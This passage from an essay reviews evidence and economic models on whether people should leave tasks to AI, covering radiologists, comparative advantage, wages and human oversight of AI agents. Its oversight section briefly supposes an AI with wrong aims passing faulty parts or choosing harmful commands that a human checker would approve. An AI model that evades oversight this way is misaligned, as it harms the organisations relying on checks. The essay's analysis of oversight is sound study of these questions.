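Even the person who double-counts improves on the weaker AI's answer, but they make the stronger AI's answer worse. The person starts to make the answer worse when the AI's precision rises above about 1.62.

Adding a person can make the result worse because they give too much weight to their own estimate. With the weaker AI, the ideal weight is 25% and the double-counter uses 40%, which is too high but does little harm. With the stronger AI, the ideal weight falls to 5% because the AI has all but one of the person's cues. The double-counter's weight falls only to 34% because they still think all 20 of their cues are new.

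Both AIs still help the double-counter, whose error falls by 0.36 with the weaker AI and by 0.43 with the stronger one. An employer who compared staff before and after they got the AI would see the benefit grow as the AI improved, and might never notice that the AI had begun to do better without them.

Correlation neglect explains only part of the difference between the two columns. Most of the difference arises because the person has little left to add to the stronger AI. Even perfect weighting improves on that AI's error by only about 0.001, compared with 0.042 with the weaker AI. At this overlap, the AI's precision can't go above 2, because by then it has all 20 of the person's cues. Double-counting turns the person's very small contribution into a loss.

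When the overlap is smaller, people remain useful for much longer as the AI improves. At an overlap of 0.1, the AI has to be nearly six times as precise as the person before it does better alone than with the person's help. When the overlap is larger, using even a weak AI can make the result worse. Suppose the person has two-thirds of the AI's cues and starts with background knowledge as precise as their own estimate. They should ignore the AI if its precision is below about 0.67 times their own, use it if the ratio is between 0.67 and 1.11, and leave the task to it if the ratio is higher. With the same background knowledge and an overlap above 0.75, the AI-assisted human is never the best choice.

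Amin and colleagues expect overlap to stay roughly constant as AI improves, because an AI that picks up cues at random from a fixed pool will keep finding cues people know and cues they don't in the same proportion. This is the model's most doubtful assumption, because new sensors or records can change the pool, and developers can choose to train an AI on what people tend to miss.

### Radiologists and the same X-ray

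Doctors who use AI to read X-rays are likely to count the same evidence twice, since they and the AI work from the same image. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's estimated probability of each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Some radiologists read the same patient under all four combinations, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how the AI changed a particular doctor's opinion of a particular patient.

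The AI, an academic system called CheXpert, used only the image. The researchers judged every answer against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's would have beaten 86% of them.

Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average it did not make them more accurate, and it slowed them by about 4%. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. So on average the radiologists did not benefit from the AI's help, even though the AI was better than most of them and they had useful information it lacked.

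Gains and losses cancel out in the average. AI help improved the radiologists' answers when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when the AI was unsure. Correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent, can explain the losses. Suppose few patients have a condition and the AI puts the chance at 30%. That is higher than usual, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will worry more. But if the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, 30% should be reassuring, because the AI's estimate takes the same shadow into account and is still low. Too little trust in the AI can't explain the losses, because someone who moves only part of the way towards the right answer still improves.

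Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists changed their minds. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own and gave it only about a quarter of the weight it should have had. In 22.5% of the assessments, someone who ignored the fact that they and the AI had read the same X-ray would have revised their judgment in the opposite direction from someone who allowed for it. AI help made the radiologists less accurate in those cases.

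The researchers then worked out who should read each X-ray, given the AI's estimate and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. They report the results mainly for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's estimate. Few cases are best decided by a radiologist who sees the estimate.

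This supports stepping aside for many X-rays, but not all. When the AI is unsure, a radiologist who hasn't seen its estimate does better than both the AI and a radiologist who has seen it. The experiment covered only one part of a radiologist's job and used an image-reading AI from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not carry over to generative AI.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone would have scored higher than the people using it. People again gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. Trusting the AI the right amount would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with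 Llama. The overlap was too small for the data to show much about double-counting.

Raising people's trust in AI could make their answers worse when they and the AI rely on much of the same evidence. Kong and colleagues show that distrust can partly cancel out correlation neglect, because someone who discounts the AI also discounts the evidence they would have counted twice.

### What a successful team has to get right

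An obvious objection is that premise 1 may be true only for now. If people do worse than the AI because they weigh evidence badly, better training or design could let them improve the result again.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out what it would take for adding a person to improve the result. Suppose the team always keeps an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Adding the person can then help or hurt only where they disagree. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the team beats it if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it. The person doesn't have to be as accurate as the AI overall.

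Clinicians often fail to meet this condition. Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. In three studies, the clinicians' first diagnoses were more accurate than the AI's advice, and their final answers were more accurate than either. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians at first, and their final answers were still less accurate than its advice.

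In Campagner and colleagues' data, clinicians working with an AI that was better than them lost far more by sticking to their own opinions than by yielding. Across the four studies where the AI was better, clinicians kept their own wrong answer in 59% to 84% of the cases where only the AI was right. They gave in to the AI in 9% to 15% of the cases where only they were right. In the study of knee scans, these rates were 84% and 9%, and the clinicians overruled the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. This fits the low weight that Agarwal's radiologists gave to the AI. It is evidence against the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues suspect, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

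### Feedback

People can hardly learn when to overrule an AI if nobody tells them who was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. Only 10 of the studies gave people the correct answer after each case. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand.

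People with AI did slightly better than the better partner alone in studies with feedback (*g* = +0.12) and slightly worse in studies without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also gave explanations (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Perhaps people find explanations persuasive whether or not the AI is right, and need feedback to learn which ones to believe. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

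In three studies with records of each case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Following the AI brings their score closer to the AI's, but to score higher than the AI, they would have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

An experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, described in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), compared different kinds of AI support among 221 people. Those who received feedback on each case scored about 7.8 percentage points higher on a later test without AI than those who received only advice. The true difference could plausibly be from about half a point to 15 points. Because people took the test without AI, it couldn't measure whether they had become better at combining their judgement with the AI's.

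People may learn very little from experience without feedback. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, participants got no explicit feedback and showed no overall learning. Many professionals are in the same position because, as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes, feedback in their work is often late or missing. For example, a radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient.

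### Better ways to show the AI's evidence

Changing what people see might help sooner than training them. In the worked example, the person sees only the AI's average. If the weaker AI listed its 30 cues instead, the person could cross out the 15 they already had and average all 35 distinct cues. Their expected error would fall to 0.571, below the AI's 0.667. Real systems can seldom list their evidence so neatly, but the calculation shows how much a good display could help.

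An interface can also spare people from weighing evidence. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. An AI scored every possible move, and the system offered players only the moves that scored close enough to the best one. The narrowest setting leaves the player one option, so the AI in effect plays alone, while the widest allows any move. The researchers used an algorithm to find the best setting in between.

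When the system limited which moves they could choose, players scored about 30% higher than players without this help and over 2% higher than the AI alone. The AI was much better than unaided players, so this is a counterexample to premise 1. Straitouri and colleagues got this result without asking players to judge when the AI was right. The drawback is that players can't choose the best move if the system leaves it out.

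People can also improve the results of an AI that has no such limits. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with suggestions from a language model did better than people without the model or the model without people, beating the stronger of the two by about 10%. All three arrangements included recommendations from a conventional planning method. The result comes from only three stock-control scenarios, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

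The evidence on explanations is more mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Advice that explained its reasoning step by step raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice, while a diagnosis alone or a list of five possible diagnoses did not clearly improve it. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed that choice 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw the reasoning.

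Part of that advantage came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step, but when it listed possible diagnoses, its first choice was right in only 13. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format.

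### Sending each case to one judge

Routing each case to either the person or the AI avoids the weighing problem. Agarwal and colleagues' calculation depends on this routing, and their AI's estimate was a useful guide to who should decide because radiologists did better on cases where the AI was unsure. Xu and colleagues gained almost nothing from a similar rule because their AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

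Campagner and colleagues cite two theoretical results that suggest people and AI are hard to combine well. One is a proof that a rule based only on each partner's overall accuracy can't, in general, beat both partners. To do that, the rule has to use information about the particular case. The other is that finding the best rule for handing cases to people is computationally infeasible in general, although an organisation may need only a fairly good one.

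Routing cases well also requires knowing how each person performs. The method in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) learns from past cases that include both the right answer and the experts' answers, but its analysis does not cover experts whose behaviour changes, for example through fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises most routing methods for assuming that an expert's performance stays constant. It cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual number. Routing can also change how people work. A radiologist who receives only the cases that the AI found difficult may start to expect disease in all of them.

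Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that we can tell whether a person and an AI complemented each other only afterwards, once the right answers are known. A good record together is evidence about the next case, but an update to the AI or a change in the patients can make that record out of date. Ferrario and colleagues add that a small gain in accuracy may not be worth the extra deliberation, monitoring and training it requires.

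None of these remedies can improve the result by more than the person's own evidence adds, and that amount can shrink when the AI gets access to more evidence. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had an advantage partly because privacy rules made clinical histories hard to use for training an AI. A system that uses both the notes and the X-ray could remove much of that advantage. The doctor would still have evidence that nobody wrote down, such as how the patient looked when they walked in.

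## If the AI is better at everything, is human work a waste?

Suppose an AI has all the evidence its human colleagues have and outperforms them at every task, even when they use its advice. Premise 1 would then be true, but that wouldn't mean the people should stop working, because someone who does a task slowly may free the AI to do something more valuable. Whether they should stop also depends on premise 2, that a person's use of a tool takes up something scarce.

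### Designs and inspections

Imagine an engineering firm with one AI and one employee. In an hour, the AI can make 12 designs or do 6 inspections, while the employee can make 1 design or do 2 inspections. The firm needs 6 inspections every hour and wants as many designs as it can get.

| Who does what | Inspections | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI inspects and the employee does nothing | 6 | 0 |
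| The AI inspects and the employee designs | 6 | 1 |
| The employee does 2 inspections, and the AI does the other 4 and then designs | 6 | 4 |

Six inspections take the AI a full hour. If the employee does 2 of them, the AI finishes the other 4 in 40 minutes and makes 4 designs in the remaining 20 minutes. The employee is worse than the AI at both jobs, but the firm would lose 4 designs an hour by sending the employee home.

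The reason is opportunity cost, which is the best alternative someone gives up by using a resource in a particular way. For each inspection, the AI gives up 2 designs, while the employee gives up only half a design. The employee therefore has a comparative advantage (a lower opportunity cost) in inspection, even though the AI inspects three times as fast. The economist David Ricardo used this reasoning in the nineteenth century to explain why a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at making everything.

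Now suppose the firm can run unlimited copies of the AI but has only one inspection rig. The copies can make all the designs the firm wants, so using one for inspections takes almost nothing away from design work. A copy can do 6 inspections an hour and the employee can do 2, so the firm loses 4 inspections for each hour the employee uses the rig, even though the employee is as skilled as before. If the firm had a second rig standing idle, the employee's 2 inspections an hour would be a gain again.

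Working with the employee may also take up the AI's time. When there is only one AI, the employee's 2 inspections save it 20 minutes, enough for 4 more designs. If the AI spends 10 minutes explaining the work and checking it, the gain falls to 2 designs, and if it spends 20 minutes, there is no gain. The argument for stepping aside therefore works only if people and AI share a scarce input, or if coordinating with people reduces output by more than they add.

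### The cost of working with people

Even a cheap and useful workforce can be not worth hiring if it is too hard to coordinate with. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, guesses that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. People can't tell ants what they want or agree on a price with them, so they don't hire them. Grace points out that AI systems can talk to people, so the comparison with ants is a poor reason to think AI would have no use for us.

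But being able to talk may not be enough. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that firms will build whole production processes around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form people can't read. Trammell agreed that it would be hard to fit people in, because one slow or unreliable step can delay the finished product or make it worse. Amdahl's law describes how a slow step limits the speed of the whole process.

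When people have to check an AI's work, it can make sense to give the AI even some steps at which people have the comparative advantage, according to Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, an AI can do several steps in a row while a person checks only the last output. For example, a data scientist might have the AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft a report, then check only the report. If the data scientist ran the analysis by hand, they would also have to check the data before starting.

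Suppose each check takes 10 minutes and the data scientist can run the analysis in 3 minutes. The AI gets the whole sequence right 70% of the time and starts again when it fails. Leaving all three steps to the AI takes about 14 minutes of the data scientist's time on average. Running the analysis by hand takes at least 23 minutes, because it adds a second check. The data scientist should leave the analysis to the AI, even though doing that step by hand is quicker than checking the AI's version.

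Data on how people use Claude fit the model. Demirer and colleagues found that AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring steps. Some workflows may suit AI from start to finish, so this doesn't prove that checks are the cause. In the model, a person also remains at the end of every sequence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise predicts that people will remain valuable as "verifiers of last resort", but describes the human advantage as precarious in the long run.

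### Will the AI's time stay scarce?

If coordination takes little effort, the case for human work depends on how scarce AI is. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that limits on computing power could preserve well-paid human work even if AI became better at everything. In his example, an hour-long medical appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI and $200 with a human doctor, but the same computing power could do electrical engineering worth $2,000. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient instead, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn elsewhere, which Smith assumes is much less.

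Readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith replied that it would still matter however abundant computing power became. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more uses for AI. As the best of those uses become more valuable, society gives up more by using AI for anything else. Rental prices for the H100, an older AI chip, support his argument. According to Patel, they are higher than three years ago, although the world now has far more computing power and better chips.

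But an employer choosing between a person and an AI cares about the price of the finished work, and for AI that price is falling fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Better software gets more work out of each chip, so a task can cost less even when the chip rents for more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that even if costs fall only fourfold a year, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. It adds that more advanced AIs might need much more computing, which would keep the best of them expensive.

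The supply of AI is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. The frontier figures are far below the number of human workers, so for some years the strongest AI will probably be more useful on other work than in many human jobs. AI time may stop being scarce much sooner for work that cheaper models can do.

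### What an hour of human work is worth

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy where AI can do all human work and computing power keeps growing. People in this economy earn at most the cost of the computing needed to replace them. In the engineering firm, an hour of the employee's inspections saves 20 minutes of the AI's time. If the AI costs $60 an hour, the employee can earn up to $20 an hour. If the AI's price falls to $3 an hour, the employee can earn only up to $1, even though their comparative advantage in inspection hasn't changed.

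The $1 may not be a pay cut in real terms, because everything the AI makes is cheaper too. Twenty minutes of the AI's time still buys 2 inspections or 4 designs, at least as much as the employee could make alone in an hour. Restrepo proves this more generally. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive economy total wages can't fall below their old level. Some workers can still lose, and the proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

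Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing without limit, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. He suggests that bottleneck work may include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, and that supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics.

Restrepo explains why AI ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, even though Ricardo's reasoning might seem to reserve some of that work for people permanently. Suppose every design needs an inspection, and AIs make all the designs while people do all the inspections. As the number of AIs grows, finished designs pile up because the number of inspections stays the same. The economy does better if some AIs inspect as well. Some supplementary work may still be left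 entirely to people because their pay is too low for automation to be worth the computing power.

As the number of AI agents grows, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, even if nobody's pay falls. Suppose all human work is worth as much as the work of 100 million AI agents. If the economy also runs 100 million agents, people earn half of all income. If it runs 9.9 billion, they earn 1%, though their work and pay haven't changed.

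How soon this might happen depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, replacing 8 billion people would take at least 80,000 times today's total, and labour's share could stay high for a long time. But AI already does some mental work with far less computing. People may keep physical work for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if moving and handling objects takes enough computing, people could keep some bottleneck tasks for a long time, though not for ever unless computing power stops growing or AI can never do those tasks.

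In Restrepo's model, human work is never a waste, because every hour of it saves some computing. But it eventually matters little to total output. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in the world he describes.

### When people and AI compete for land and energy

In Restrepo's model, workers can always go back to the old way of producing things, but they would need land to grow food. If AI makes that land more valuable for data centres or solar panels, they may not be able to afford it. This is Barnett's main argument against relying on comparative advantage in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He argues that the principle implies people gain from trading with AI, but not that they gain enough to buy food.

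Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, *Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ. If AI can do everything people can, adding AIs increases *L*. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, a tenfold increase in labour cuts wages by 60% if capital and technology stay the same. If capital also grows tenfold, wages don't change.

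But land doesn't grow with investment. If land has an exponent of 0.1, so that *b* is 0.3, each tenfold increase in both labour and capital cuts wages by about 21%. Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett thinks it probably will for many years, but he doubts it can do so for ever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

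In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and the shortage of labour would push pay back up. AIs remove this floor if they can keep working for less than it costs to feed a person. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses, since his formula contains no dates, but the mechanism is sound wherever people and AI need the same scarce input, as with the inspection rig.

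Smith accepts much of this. He notes that horses were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, but they took up urban land and people's time that owners could put to more profitable use. When he reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only said plentiful, well-paid work was possible, and that such work requires limits on AI that don't also apply to people. He wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need. Smith and Barnett therefore disagree mainly about whether such limits will exist.

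Trade also depends on both sides being able to keep what they own. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky notes that Europeans did not find it more profitable to leave Native Americans their land and trade with them. Comparative advantage means an AI or its owner can gain from people's work, but it gives them no reason to respect people's property.

### Building AI that works with experts

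The economist David Autor and James Manyika, a Google executive, argued in The Atlantic in August 2025 that developers should build AI that collaborates with doctors, teachers and builders. They compared automating a job imperfectly to jumping halfway across a canyon, and predicted that AI would not be able to make the whole jump, in a meaningful sense, for most of the next decade.

Their best evidence comes from aviation. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to a startled crew who had little recent practice flying by hand. They stalled a working aircraft, and it crashed. A head-up display, by contrast, projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. According to The Atlantic, airlines have found that pilots who land with these displays have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres than automatic landing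 systems. So a tool that does less can get a better result when a person may have to take over.

Autor and Manyika don't oppose automation where it works completely, as it does in lifts. Their case depends on the forecast that automation won't fully handle most expert work. Within about a year, that forecast looked too cautious for some creative work. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had amateurs and 180 creative-industry workers design small computer games with an AI coding agent. Participants could send the agent instructions three times, testing the game in between. To make games without people, the researchers had another AI model write one short design, which the same coding agent carried out without testing or revision.

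Players still offered more for the AI's games, an average of $0.47 compared with $0.37 for the amateurs', in a market where they could pay to play a game instead of a very basic version of it. The professionals' games also sold for significantly less than the AI's. Both the amateurs and the professionals had expected to beat the AI, and even people who had watched it design a game did worse than it did.

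This is strong evidence for premise 1 in a task that many people would have called a matter of taste. It is less obvious whether the human designers wasted anything, since the AI can make as many games as anyone wants even if people make them too. The scarce input is the player's time. A minute spent on an amateur's game can't be spent on an AI's game worth 10 cents more.

Running a studio also involves far more than designing a small game in a few minutes. Autor and Manyika's forecast has already failed for some tasks, including the written diagnostic cases on which Microsoft's system beat doctors, but these results don't show that AI can take over whole professions. Autor and Manyika's advice is still sound for jobs in which AI does most of the work and a person has to step in when it fails.

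### When people want a person

Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for years, but people still pay to watch human champions because they want to see what a person can do. The human player is part of the result, so someone can accept premise 4, that only the result matters, and still want a person to do the work.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas (2026) expects a growing share of spending in rich countries to go to what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of the value. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will have more money left for these services, much as cheaper food once freed money for manufactured goods. Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets on things such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

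Trammell doubts that the pattern will last. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he grants that some goods are "human-intrinsic", so the usual argument that labour's share will collapse is incomplete. But in a comment on Imas's essay, he notes that we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. Inventors kept creating new things to buy, and AI could speed this up. Imas replies that performers are a small part of the category, which employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. That figure is weak evidence about the future, since most customers have never been able to choose an AI nurse or teacher that was just as good.

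Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people value work more when a human made it. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and found that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to an AI-generated one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference for people in their market for games. Players offered about 7 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had made them and 6 cents more when they did, and that change could easily be due to chance. Perhaps people care more about who made a picture they will own than about who made a game they will play for a minute. Neither experiment tested care or teaching, where most of the jobs are.

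Restrepo questions whether the preference would hold in medicine, asking if parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most parents probably wouldn't, but they might want the AI to make the diagnosis and a person to explain it. Imas told Patel that he would count such a job as relational even if AI did everything except the explaining, and that nobody has yet collected the data to show how many such jobs there are.

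### Who gets the income

A good allocation of work can still leave people poor. When a firm with one rig moves its employee off the rig, output rises by 4 inspections an hour. The firm could keep paying the employee's full wage and still be better off, but nothing in the calculation requires it to. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that comparative advantage can hold while wages collapse and the gains go to the owners of capital.

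The reverse is also possible. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because people also get income from other sources, such as investments. Their company, Mechanize, would profit from that automation, but they are right to distinguish wages from income. Someone who owns nothing would have that other income only if a government or a benefactor paid them. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Politics would determine whether people could keep such payments once their work no longer mattered to the economy.

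Restrepo notes that if AI drives up the price of land, wages and rents combined would still rise. A worker who owns a field could therefore gain from the same change that makes food unaffordable for a worker who rents.

Even a lasting preference for human work might not benefit the people who do it now. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) notes that women, migrants and people on lower incomes do a disproportionate share of care work. If customers start paying more for a human carer, an agency could keep the extra money.

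## Can people still catch the AI's mistakes?

If an engineering firm gives its only inspection rig to an AI, it gains 4 inspections an hour, provided the AI is trying to find faults. If the AI is trying to pass as many parts as it can, the firm ships faulty parts faster. Under premise 3, the AI has the right aim, so this problem doesn't arise. People who reject the premise want someone to keep the power to stop the AI, even if that person would use the rig less well.

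An overseer of this kind is there to catch the rare action that would do grave damage, and the system whose work looks good although its aims are wrong. This differs from the job of a second reader of X-rays, who is there to raise average accuracy. An overseer could therefore be worth having even if they slightly lowered average accuracy.

### When a check pays

Suppose a company's AI agent sends commands to the database that holds its customer records, and a programmer has to approve each one. Whether the approval is worth the trouble depends on six numbers:

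- *p*, the chance that a command is harmful
- *d*, the detection rate, or the share of harmful commands that the programmer stops
- *L*, the loss if a harmful command runs
- *c*, the cost of checking one command
- *f*, the share of good commands that the programmer stops by mistake
- *v*, the value of a good command

The check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *v*

The left side is the average loss the programmer prevents per command. The right side is the cost of the programmer's time plus the value of the good commands that never run.

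Suppose one command in 1,000 would wipe the records, which would cost $1 million. Each check costs $50, and the programmer wrongly blocks 2% of good commands, which are worth $1,000 each. Checking then costs about $70 per command, with $50 for time and just under $20 for lost work.

| Chance of harm (*p*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Average loss prevented | Cost of checking | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
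| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | $500 | about $70 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $50 | about $70 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $50 | about $70 | No |

The break-even detection rate in the first case is only 7%, so a programmer who misses nine harmful commands out of ten is still worth employing. This is a strong argument for oversight when the possible loss is large. The last row supports stepping aside. If the AI becomes ten times more reliable, even a good checker costs more than they save, unless the company also gives the AI wider powers and *L* grows.

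The rule uses a single detection rate for all harmful commands, which probably overstates how often the programmer would catch them. As developers remove the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are likely to look right. Wrong aims make this worse, because a capable AI could deliberately choose a harmful command that the programmer would approve.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Automation researchers first worried about automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes flight simulations in which experienced pilots made dangerous decisions after receiving faulty advice, and a study in which radiologists missed cancers because a computer had failed to mark them.

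Training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half, chosen at random, received sound advice from GPT-4o on every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice 73.3%.

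Since only half of the cases contained errors, the 11.6-point gap probably understates the harm from wrong advice. If both groups of physicians did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on each of the other three. But the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell how many of the flawed cases the physicians would have got right by themselves. The trial also included errors far more often than a good system makes them. A physician who had found one bad answer in six cases had reason to look for another, while a programmer who approves 50 commands a day, with one in 1,000 harmful, would see a harmful one about once a month.

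This seems to conflict with Campagner and colleagues' data, in which clinicians seldom switched to the AI's answer when they were right and it was wrong. But those clinicians had committed to a diagnosis before they saw any advice. An overseer usually sees the AI's proposal first and has no answer of their own to defend. Asking overseers for their own answer first might help them catch more mistakes, but it would lose most of the time the AI saves.

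### Losing practice

An overseer also needs to be able to do some of the work, or they won't notice when the AI does it badly. Sánchez reports a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. If the doctors had lost skill, they would also have been less likely to notice a growth that the AI missed.

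The study compared only two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies, which don't establish how large the effects are or how long they last. The benefit of feedback in Cabitza and Vicente's experiment also suggests that loss of skill is not inevitable. To keep its overseers competent, an organisation could regularly give them cases to do by hand and tell them how they did, but it would have to pay for the extra hours.

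### More work than people can review

Detection also depends on how much there is to check. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

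The total number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with:

| Share of proposed changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully and found nothing to say, so silent approvals don't directly measure how well people catch mistakes. Because there were so many more changes, the total number that people commented on probably rose even as the share fell.

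Supporters of stepping aside can point out that the code did not obviously get worse. The number of changes that reversed earlier ones grew more slowly than the total number of changes, so their share fell slightly. Nor did that share rise among individual developers' changes after they adopted AI. Perhaps human reviewers had been catching few serious faults, or automated reviewers caught them instead. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The data would probably not include a fault that destroys the customer records once in several years.

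### When skipping the check is the sensible choice

People can stop checking an AI's work even when they aren't tired, careless or mistaken about the AI. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) argue that this happens because the worker who decides how much to check has less to lose than the employer. In their model, the worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves.

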